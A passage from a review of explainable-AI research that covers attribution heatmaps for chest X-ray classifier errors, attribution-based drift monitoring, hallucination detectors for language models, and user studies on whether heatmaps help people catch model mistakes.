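A classifier can also miss a disease that is present. Among the findings DenseNet did not flag, those it missed tended to have more concentrated maps than the correct negatives. Higher enrichment therefore pointed towards error, with an AUROC for correctness of 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi, all well below the 0.5 expected by chance. In these near misses, the network detected evidence in the chest but not enough to cross the threshold.

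Zain and colleagues saw something similar. In one of their three networks, about half of the missed findings were "attentive" misses, in which the map highlighted the abnormality but the network did not report it. All the enlarged hearts that network missed were attentive misses.

A near miss has a small margin, so confidence mostly reveals it already. The margin's AUROC for DenseNet's unflagged findings was 0.70 to 0.84, and with the model tuned at NIH, enrichment added at most 0.002. Refitting on local labels did bring real gains:

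| | Gain from enrichment, tuned at NIH | Gain from enrichment, refitted locally |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, Stanford | +0.001 | +0.030 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | +0.002 | +0.024 |
| ViT, Stanford | +0.008 | +0.052 |

This is the best result for heatmaps in the study. The largest gain came where confidence was weakest, for missed findings at Stanford, where the transformer's margin had an AUROC of only 0.585. But the refitting was an exploratory analysis added afterwards, and a hospital would need its own labelled cases to repeat it. Chapagai and colleagues recommend using such cases to set new thresholds and recalibrate confidence. New thresholds seem more urgent, since only one of 121 oedema cases was detected.

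### How far the result can be trusted

The NIH labels are the weakest part of the data. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), neither the reports nor the software that extracted the labels is public, so outsiders cannot repeat the extraction. Qiu cites a radiologist's review of about 700 images from this collection and one other, in which the share of positive labels that were correct was mostly 10 to 30 percentage points lower than documented. Software can also miss a disease that is present, so some of the "wrong" flags at NIH were probably right.

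The likely effect of such mistakes is easy to work out. If a share q of the flags counted as wrong are actually correct, and their maps resemble those of other correct flags, the measured AUROC is

(1 − q) · (true AUROC) + q · 0.5

With a true AUROC of 0.62 and q = 0.3, the measured value is 0.58. Mislabelling of this sort can lower a useful score's AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it, so it would not by itself produce DenseNet's 0.484 or the negative weight. It also can't explain the results at Stanford, where several radiologists agreed on the labels and enrichment was still at chance.

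The Hanoi X-rays differ from the others in beam direction as well as labels. In all of them, the beam passed through the body from back to front, while in almost two in five of the NIH X-rays it passed from front to back. The study can't separate the effect of beam direction from that of the labels or the mix of findings.

A more serious limitation is that the study tested only one summary statistic for each map. Another, such as the disagreement between attribution methods, might do better. For DenseNet, LIME's enrichment correlated only weakly with that of Grad-CAM and SHAP, so there was plenty of disagreement to measure. The study also didn't test how radiologists read the maps. A radiologist looks at the shape of the highlighted area and compares it with the X-ray underneath, which a ratio of two shares doesn't capture. Randomised trials are needed to test how clinicians perform with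 such maps.

### Monitoring a whole hospital

Attributions may be more useful for noticing that something has changed across many patients. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed the following check for models that work on tables of data:

1. Compute SHAP values for validation data like those the model was trained on.
2. Compute them for the new, unlabelled data.
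3. Train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of SHAP values apart.
4. Read its AUROC on examples it has not seen. A value near 0.5 means that the model is using its features as before.

The classifier's coefficients then indicate which features changed. The check ignores features the model doesn't use, because their SHAP values stay at zero no matter how the data change. It can also detect changes that don't show up in any single feature. In one experiment, the model had learned to multiply two features, which had become slightly correlated in the new data. A standard test missed this change when applied to each feature separately but clearly detected it when applied to the SHAP values.

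But attributions can change without any loss of accuracy. In one example from Mougan and colleagues, the model is f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ runs from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 1 to 2. In the new data, the two ranges are swapped. The SHAP value of x₁ moves from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5, so the check almost certainly flags the change. If the true answer is still the sum of the two features, the model is exactly as accurate as before.

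Errors can also increase without any change in the attributions. In a concept shift, the inputs look the same but the correct answers change, as when buying habits changed during the pandemic. Attributions depend only on the model and its inputs, so they stay the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis that extends the method, acknowledges this limit and leaves the method's use on images as an open question.

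In the chest X-ray study, enrichment changed at the outside hospitals, but DenseNet's overall median hid much of the change. That median, taken over all flags, moved by only about 0.01 at either site because the mix of findings also differed. Within individual findings, DenseNet's maps became less concentrated for five of six at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. The transformer's maps became more concentrated overall at Stanford and changed in both directions in Hanoi. The first hypothesis therefore held for DenseNet within findings and failed for the transformer.

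A monitor based on flags also misses the network's failure on a disease it stops flagging, because that disease contributes no maps. DenseNet's near-total failure on oedema at Stanford therefore could not show up in the enrichment of its flags. Stable maps don't guarantee that a network remains reliable either. Chapagai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mamun and colleagues in which the share of attribution inside the lungs hardly changed at an outside hospital while the network's calibration got worse.

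Hospitals can also monitor a model's predictions without using attribution. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) compared batches of a model's outputs at each site with a reference distribution. Monitoring the sites separately detected simulated changes better than pooling them, by 1.4 to 10.3 per cent on a score that combines missed changes with false alarms. But *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9 per cent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

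## Errors of language models: attribution, attention and gradient signals

An image classifier makes one prediction per picture, but a large language model makes hundreds per answer because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the tokens it has already written. An attribution therefore explains a single token, and the inputs include the model's own earlier tokens. For a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 200, a complete set of attributions has 119,900 scores.

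Most of this research concerns hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that the documents in the prompt don't support. If a model misreports a document, the relevant passage is part of the input, so a low score for it is informative. If the model answers from memory, the fact comes from its weights and the question only triggers it. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the attribution scores are 2 for "Australia" and 1 for "capital". A model that correctly answered "Canberra" could have exactly the same scores, because the mistake comes from what the first model stored during training and not from any word in the question.

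### Attribution, attention and weight gradients

Researchers look for signs of hallucination in three quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | What it measures | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Contribution of an earlier token to the score of one output token | One per earlier token |
| Attention weight | How heavily one token draws on an earlier one | One per pair of tokens, in every attention head |
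| Gradient with respect to the weights | How fast the loss changes when a weight changes | One per weight |

An attention head is a unit that mixes information from earlier tokens. A model has hundreds of them, and the output of each at position u is

Oᵤ = Σᵢ Aᵤᵢ Vᵢ

where Aᵤᵢ is the attention weight and Vᵢ is a list of numbers, the value vector, that token i passes on. As Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out, a token with a large attention weight has little influence if its value vector is small. With a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, it contributes 0.09. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2.

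Bacha and George used gradients with respect to a network's weights to find which training images had influenced a prediction. These gradients can also serve as a fingerprint of how the network processes an input, but they don't give scores to individual words.

### A second model as a check on the first

*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) compared the attributions of two models that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records. One was XGBoost, a conventional model that combines many decision trees, trained on 8,000 admissions. The other was Qwen 2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which had only four labelled examples in its prompt.

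XGBoost was right for 82.3 per cent of 300 test patients and the language model for 68.3 per cent. The confidence score in the language model's output was about 0.94 for nearly every patient, whether or not its answer was right.

XGBoost's attributions were SHAP scores. The language model's were self-reported rather than calculated, since the model itself wrote the list of the five most important features. The team measured disagreement as 1 − τ, where τ is the rank correlation between the two top-five lists, so identical lists score 0 and completely opposite rankings score 2. The average was 1.40, and the lists typically shared fewer than two features.

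The team then trained calibrators to predict whether the language model was right. The calibrators' inputs were four measures of disagreement between the lists, both models' confidence, and the difference in confidence.

| Confidence score | Failure-detection AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's own | 0.533 | 0.254 |
| Logistic regression | 0.551 | 0.043 |
| Decision trees | 0.710 | 0.080 |

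The improvement in calibration is weak evidence for the attributions. Giving every patient a confidence of 0.683 would calibrate the model without detecting any errors, and the logistic regression came close to doing this.

The AUROC of 0.710 is more interesting, but Dasula and colleagues do not report how the calibrator performs without XGBoost's confidence or without the attributions. Their other results suggest that XGBoost could account for the whole gain. Both models were correct for 196 patients, only XGBoost for 51, only the language model for 9, and neither for 44. Because there are two possible answers, the models agreed on 240 patients. The language model was correct for 82 per cent of those patients, but for only 15 per cent of the 60 on whom the models disagreed.

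Trusting the language model whenever XGBoost agrees with it, without using any attributions, gives an AUROC of about 0.75. This rule classifies 82 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 77 per cent for the calibrator. However, a hospital that had XGBoost could use its predictions directly.

XGBoost's confidence may also explain why the simpler calibrator did so badly. The language model was right 54 per cent of the time when XGBoost's confidence was low, 74 per cent when it was medium and 65 per cent when it was high. Unlike decision trees, a logistic regression on that confidence alone cannot use a relation that rises and then falls.

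### Gradients from a reply the model never gave

Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, need no second predictor, but they do need access to the language model's weights. Their method works as follows:

1. Put a fixed reply, such as "Sure", after the question, and compute the loss, which is high if the model gives that reply a low probability.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to one set of weights in each layer.
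3. Measure how closely its direction matches the average gradient for questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer.
4. Pass these similarities to a small network trained to predict whether the model's actual answer is right.

The team tested eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the models on one of these sets, TriviaQA. Semantic entropy compares the meanings of ten sampled answers.

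| Method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether it is right | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Classifier on last-layer activations | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Top probability | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Grad Detect | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Kamat and colleagues report that Grad Detect is 3 to 8 percentage points more accurate than confidence-based methods. On TriviaQA, it led the top probability by 5 to 7 points and semantic entropy by 3 to 6, although they give the lead over semantic entropy as 10 to 12 points in their text. The lead is consistent across all eleven models. Part of it may come from training, since Grad Detect learns from labelled right and wrong answers and the top probability involves no such training.

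Because the reply is always "Sure", the gradient depends on the question but not on the answer the model wrote. Grad Detect therefore predicts which questions a model will get wrong, and would give two different answers to the same question the same score. It might be detecting obscure subjects or awkward wording. A classifier that uses only the text of the question would test this, but the baselines don't include one.

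### Detectors that use attention

Some tokens, known as attention sinks, receive a lot of attention from later tokens despite carrying little meaning. Binkowski and colleagues compute a sink score for each token, roughly the average attention it receives from later tokens. Their detector, SinkProbe, passes the highest scores from each attention head to a logistic regression trained on labelled answers.

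SinkProbe had the best AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, usually by less than 0.02. The methods it was compared with all used attention too, so the comparison doesn't show whether SinkProbe improves on plain confidence.

*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) did include that baseline. Its detector, CHARM, treats tokens as points and attention weights as links between them, and a trained network passes information along the links. CHARM can also use the language model's internal activations. The table gives AUROCs for two tasks that require finding the hallucinated tokens, followed by three that require judging whole answers.

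| Task | Token probabilities | Best classifier on activations | CHARM, attention only | CHARM, attention and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a document | 0.498 | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.722 |
| News summaries | 0.544 | 0.713 | 0.754 | 0.709 |
| Facts about films | 0.586 | 0.770 | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Pronouns and gender bias | 0.645 | 0.766 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
| Mathematics | 0.545 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.808 |

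Attention carries information about errors that token probabilities lack. It was most useful when the source text was in the prompt, as expected, since attention measures where the model draws its information from. Much of the error signal is simple. A classifier that used only the balance of attention between the prompt and the answer scored 0.719 and 0.744 on the first two tasks.

### Tracing an answer to the retrieved documents

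Many systems search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, use attribution to check whether the answer depends on those passages. They apply layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to every token of the answer and find that connecting words such as "the" depend mostly on nearby words in the same sentence, while content words also depend on the passages. Hallucinated content words tend to depend mostly on nearby words, as connecting words do.

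The team's detector splits the passages and the answer into fragments and ignores the connecting words. For each answer fragment, it selects the earlier fragments with the highest relevance. It then gives all of these to a small language model, already trained to judge whether one text supports another, which classifies the answer fragment as hallucinated or not. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for answers written by four models.

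| Detector | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of repeated answers | 0.676 | 0.581 | 0.439 | 0.439 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.786 | 0.770 |
| Earlier LRP method, without fragments | 0.735 | 0.759 | 0.817 | 0.808 |
| LRP with fragments | 0.766 | 0.818 | 0.822 | 0.897 |

About half of the Llama 7B answers contained hallucinations, so flagging every answer would score 0.68. In the table, only the two LRP methods score higher.

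The new detector's advantage may have little to do with attribution, because its final step takes the text as input. The main comparison doesn't include the same small model with fragments chosen another way, for example by their similarity to the answer, so it is unclear how much the relevance scores contribute.

### Training on one language and testing on another

All these detectors learn from labelled answers, so they could fail on answers unlike the ones they were trained on. When Frasca and colleagues tested CHARM on news summaries, its AUROC was 0.754 after training on summaries but 0.641 after training on document questions. On document questions, its AUROC was 0.748 after training on such questions but 0.655 after training on summaries.

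In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested transfer between languages with a detector that uses token probabilities and the changes in activations and attention from layer to layer. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about attributions and weight gradients. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, in English and in Arabic translation. HalluScore is a separate set of Arabic questions.

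| Model | Arabic, trained on Arabic | Arabic, trained on English | Arabic, trained on HalluScore | English, trained on English | English, trained on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Silma | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
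| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

Changing the language made almost no difference for Phi-4-mini, but the detector performed below chance in both directions for Silma, a model optimised for Arabic. Alansari and colleagues found that transfer worked better for models whose internal features for English and Arabic overlapped.

The test was also somewhat easier than real use, because the team rescaled the features using the whole set of answers in the new language, which a detector judging its first Arabic answer would not have. Someone who looked only at the F1 score might also miss the failure. After training on English, Silma's detector scored 0.77 on Arabic, but nearly two thirds of those answers were hallucinated, so flagging all of them would have scored 0.79.

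### Can a person read the cause?

A signal that helps a trained detector may be useless to a person looking for the cause of an error. The tokens with the highest sink scores were mostly special markers, spaces and punctuation. Highlighting a full stop doesn't show a reader what to correct, even if the attention it receives helps predict a hallucination. Binkowski and colleagues call the signal correlational.

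For Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, Grad Detect was 76.2 per cent accurate using all layers, 75.1 per cent using the last five and 74.0 per cent using the first five. Kamat and colleagues present the method as giving insight into where in a network failures originate, but if it works about as well with almost any part of the network, it hasn't located their origin.

Explanations that the model writes itself are easy to read but may be unfaithful. In another experiment, Dasula and colleagues added XGBoost's top five features for each patient to the prompt, without any worked examples. The language model then almost always agreed with XGBoost on whether a shared feature raised or lowered the risk, up from 60 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose only from 49 to 52 per cent, so a doctor would have read sensible reasons for predictions that were little better than chance.

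Attribution to retrieved passages comes closest to being useful to a person. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a model explained how to make sesame milk and cited passage 2, although none of the passages directly described the method. They found the hallucination hard to spot in a heatmap of single tokens, but their map of fragments showed that the statement depended mainly on passages 1 and 3 and on the model's own earlier text.

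They also tested such maps on 100 answers by hiding fragments from the model. Hiding high-relevance fragments affected the output much more than hiding low-relevance ones, so the maps identified text that the model was using. Someone still has to read that text to check whether it supports the answer.

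## What people do with heatmaps when the model is wrong

The participants in the two dog-breed studies by Adebayo and colleagues rated whole models. A doctor using a finished model has the narrower task of deciding whether to believe its prediction for one patient. When that prediction is wrong, a heatmap is useful only if it makes her doubt the prediction.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

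*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, December 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine short case descriptions (vignettes) of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

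Clinicians saw two vignettes without AI, to set a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six used a standard model, and three used a model that the team had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The team randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps of the chest X-ray. Baseline accuracy was 73.0 per cent, and the table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

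| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Adding heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model. The confidence interval for this recovery runs from −2.7 to +7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but they clearly didn't undo the harm.

The heatmaps did show evidence of the model's bias. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But to recognise the bias from a coloured patch, a clinician would have had to guess that the model was responding to the bone, connect bone density with age, and realise that age was driving the diagnosis. A clinician who did all this and ignored the model would only have been back at the baseline of diagnosing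 without it.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, compared heatmaps with a much simpler aid, similar pictures from the training data. They asked 320 people online to accept or reject a network's label for a photograph. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. One group saw nothing else, and each of the others saw one addition:

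- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small region that keeps the class score high
- a map of the most conspicuous object, made by software that ignores the classifier
- the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class

Each group had 30 to 35 people, and each person made 30 decisions. The team had dropped the gradient map, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions on unaltered photographs, separately for right and wrong predictions.

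| Addition | ImageNet, prediction right | ImageNet, prediction wrong | Dog breeds, prediction right | Dog breeds, prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 60.8 | 75.1 | 41.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1 | 59.4 | 77.9 | 39.5 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7 | 60.3 | 79.0 | 32.5 |
| Conspicuous object | 83.8 | 60.4 | 71.2 | 46.2 |
| Similar photographs | 89.3 | 63.3 | 79.6 | 33.0 |

With both attribution methods, people accepted more of the right predictions and caught fewer of the wrong ones. Most of these differences are small, but with Extremal Perturbation the share of wrong dog breeds that people caught was about nine percentage points lower. People caught errors at least as well with the map that ignored the classifier as with either attribution method, so there is little sign that they learned anything about the network's mistakes from the attributions.

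Heatmaps can seem to improve people's decisions when they only make people more willing to accept the network's predictions. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how accurate people would be on ImageNet's natural mix of right and wrong predictions, where the network is right about 73 per cent of the time. Estimated accuracy rose from 84.8 per cent without a map to as much as 88.8 per cent with one. Most of the photographs in that mix are easy ones that the network labels correctly, and Grad-CAM users accepted 98 per cent of those, compared with 92 per cent for people without a map. A hospital that counted only correct decisions might conclude that the maps were working, even if its staff caught no more errors than before.

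Showing people similar photographs helped them on ImageNet. When the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", for example, they could see that real lorikeets have different colours. Across all images, including those altered to fool the network, people shown similar photographs were right 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for those shown Grad-CAM and 72.4 per cent for those shown neither. On dogs, similar photographs lowered accuracy from 61.7 to 57.2 per cent. The retrieved photographs often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and a person who can't tell the two apart will take the resemblance as confirmation of the network's label.

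The team repeated the ImageNet comparison with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw similar photographs were right 76.7 per cent of the time, while the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0 per cent of the time. The groups are tiny, but knowing how the maps work apparently didn't make up for their shortcomings.

### Choosing among four maps

In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people could rely on what they knew about birds or dogs. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) removed most of that advantage by using bird species and hiding the class names. It included 19 studies with 50 people each, covering Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be easier to explain.

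In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. For the three other networks, they believed between 54 and 63 per cent of the wrong predictions.

In the main task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes side by side and chose the class they thought was correct. In a separate question, they chose the class they thought the network had predicted. The table gives the percentage of correct choices with Grad-CAM. Random guessing would score 25%.

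| Question | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which class is correct? | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| Which class did the network predict? | 69.2 | 53.6 |

When the network was wrong, people could identify the class it had predicted about half of the time, but they did no better than guessing at identifying the true class. They may have assumed the predicted class was correct, since its heatmap can look just as convincing when the prediction is wrong.

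*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, which are unreliable, and for how it presents networks that compare an image with stored examples. These criticisms matter less for the Grad-CAM results above, which come from a choice among four options. A more important limit is that no group did the task without explanations, though with the class names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for choosing.

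Participants still valued the explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

Both teams also checked whether maps were more useful when they more closely matched a box around the object. Kim and colleagues found almost no relation between the fit and people's confidence in the prediction. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.22 between the fit and correct decisions. Grading maps by such boxes is therefore a poor way to tell whether they will help people.

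### Huskies, leaves and foxes

A heatmap might also teach people how a model behaves, so that they can anticipate its mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested this with their husky and wolf classifier, but they had no comparison group. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) reran the task with 242 people, each of whom saw one kind of explanation or none.

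The experiment had three rounds. In each round, participants studied five photographs with the network's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new photographs without heatmaps. Half of the network's answers were wrong, so being able to tell huskies from wolves did not help participants predict them. One control group got maps of whatever stood out in the photograph, computed without the network.

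The team ran the same experiment on two more tasks. In one, 240 people worked with a network that told apart two plant families by their similarly shaped leaves. In the other, 241 people worked with an ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. The table gives the percentage of the network's answers that participants predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds.

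| Maps seen while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control map | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

These results are good evidence that heatmaps can reveal a shortcut. With Grad-CAM, people predicted the biased network's answers 21 points better than without a map. Someone who has learned that the network responds to snow can predict that it will mislabel a husky in snow. On the leaf images, people also did significantly better with each of the gradient map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad than with no map, but no method helped on the fox images.

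The control maps lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points on the animals but raised it slightly on the leaves. With about 30 people per group, differences this small could easily be chance, so they are weak evidence for Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The control group does show that the gains with real maps didn't come merely from having something extra to look at.

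The best explanation of why the foxes were different is that a map shows only where the important evidence is, so the viewer has to work out what it is. If the map highlights the background, anyone can see that one background is snow and another is grass. But both fox species have ears, so if the map highlights those, the relevant property might be their length, shape or fur colour.

The team tested this idea by measuring how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes look. The more alike they were, the less the maps helped, and the regions in the fox task were highly similar with every method. Faithfulness, as measured by a deletion test, didn't explain the failure. The evidence is a correlation across only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. For example, the fox network may not follow any rule simple enough to learn from 15 photographs. Fel (2024), a member of the team,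 likewise concludes in the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* that these methods can identify biases in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones.

### Explaining the doubt

An explanation of the model's uncertainty could be more useful for catching errors than an explanation of its prediction. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, built a score called egRUE for this purpose. They train a decoder to reconstruct the input from the network's internal representation, on the assumption that both the decoder and the network do worse on unfamiliar inputs. The score is

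uncertainty = Σⱼ ωⱼ · |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|

where x̂ⱼ is the reconstructed value of feature j and ωⱼ is the feature's share of the attribution, calculated with Expected Gradients. Each term is that feature's contribution to the uncertainty. If two features have reconstruction errors of 0.8 and 0.2 and attribution shares of 0.25 and 0.75, they contribute 0.20 and 0.15, for a total of 0.35.

In one case, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man. The prediction's uncertainty was 0.916, and 0.48 of it came from the feature "smoker". An oncologist commented that a yes or no was not enough and that one had to know how much the man smoked. This attribution is more useful than a coloured region because the doctor can see from it what to ask next.

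egRUE had the best or joint best AUROC for detecting errors on all four medical datasets. It scored slightly higher than the entropy of the model's output probabilities on lung cancer (0.835 against 0.814) and tied with it on colorectal cancer (0.812).

In a user study, five medical experts reviewed nine blood cell images. For each image, they saw the model's prediction and an uncertainty score and said how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw which parts of the image contributed to the uncertainty and reported whether their confidence in the prediction had changed.

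| Three images each | Effect of the explanation on confidence |
|---|---|
| Right prediction, low uncertainty | Increased |
| Wrong prediction, high uncertainty | Decreased |
| Wrong prediction, low uncertainty | Mixed |

When shown only the score, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises for right predictions and falls for wrong ones. The changes in the first two rows are in the right direction, and the experts were judging images from their own field.

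But in those two rows the score was already a good guide, so an expert who took it more seriously on a second look would have changed in the same way. The study included no correct predictions with high uncertainty, so it couldn't show whether the explanations also make people doubt good answers. The third row is the hardest test, because there the score is misleading. In four of its 15 responses, the experts became more confident in a wrong prediction, explaining that the highlighted uncertainty matched their own doubts. They seem to have believed the answer partly because the model found the same things difficult as they did. The study also had no control group and measured reported confidence, not final diagnoses.

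### Can the reader check the answer?

Explanations rarely help people make better decisions than they or the AI would make alone. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that this is because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze does this well, because following it is much easier than finding it. Fok and Weld add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation method.

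The theory fits most of the results above. Participants could see the mistake by comparing a bee-eater with three lorikeets, but not by comparing two nearly identical dog breeds. A highlighted patch on an X-ray doesn't establish that the patient has pneumonia. The theory doesn't cover the husky experiment, because there the maps helped people learn a model's general rule rather than verify a particular answer.

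In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a measure for the written justifications that language models give with their answers. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader judged it correctly without the justification. The score is how often readers judge correctly with the justification, averaged over the four groups. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a reader who believes every answer also judges correctly 90 per cent of the time, but scores only 0.5.

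Giving right and wrong predictions equal weight applies part of this correction to the results of Nguyen and colleagues. On ImageNet, people's accuracy is 73.2 per cent with nothing added, 74.3 with Grad-CAM and 76.3 with similar photographs. On dogs, the figures are 58.4, 58.7 and 56.3. Most of Grad-CAM's apparent four-point benefit in the natural mix of right and wrong predictions disappears.

Zhu and colleagues had 19 students judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6 per cent of answers correctly without the justification and 80.9 per cent with it. Each figure comes from about 150 judgments, so the drop may be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.

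For larger tests, the team used language models as readers. More accurate models tended to have lower scores, mainly because the flaws in their justifications for wrong answers were harder to spot. Rewriting the justifications in a different style didn't help. Scores improved when the team compared a justification with other answers the model had given or checked facts externally, both of which added outside information that a heatmap doesn't contain.

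Other recent user studies mostly agree that showing people a heatmap with a prediction helps them little more than showing the prediction alone. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, even though the map condition always came last and any benefit of practice would have raised its score.

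Maps can still change how much people trust a model. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed 65 graduate students gradient maps from ordinary networks and from networks trained to resist attacks and produce smoother maps. On a five-point scale, the students' average trust in the classification was 2.02 for the ordinary networks and 3.14 for the specially trained ones, even though the ordinary networks were about 90 per cent accurate on normal test images and the others about 80 per cent. The specially trained networks withstand attacks far better, but the students had only the maps to judge by.

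*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that explanations people could verify helped them check the evidence when looking for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. The AI's advice was right in 18 cases and wrong in 6. Those six were the same for every participant, so the effect of wrong advice is hard to separate from the difficulty of those X-rays.

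The accuracy improvement in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* comes from a study in which the AI's advice was always correct. Under those conditions, any explanation that makes people more willing to agree with the AI would raise accuracy, even one that would make them accept wrong advice just as readily.
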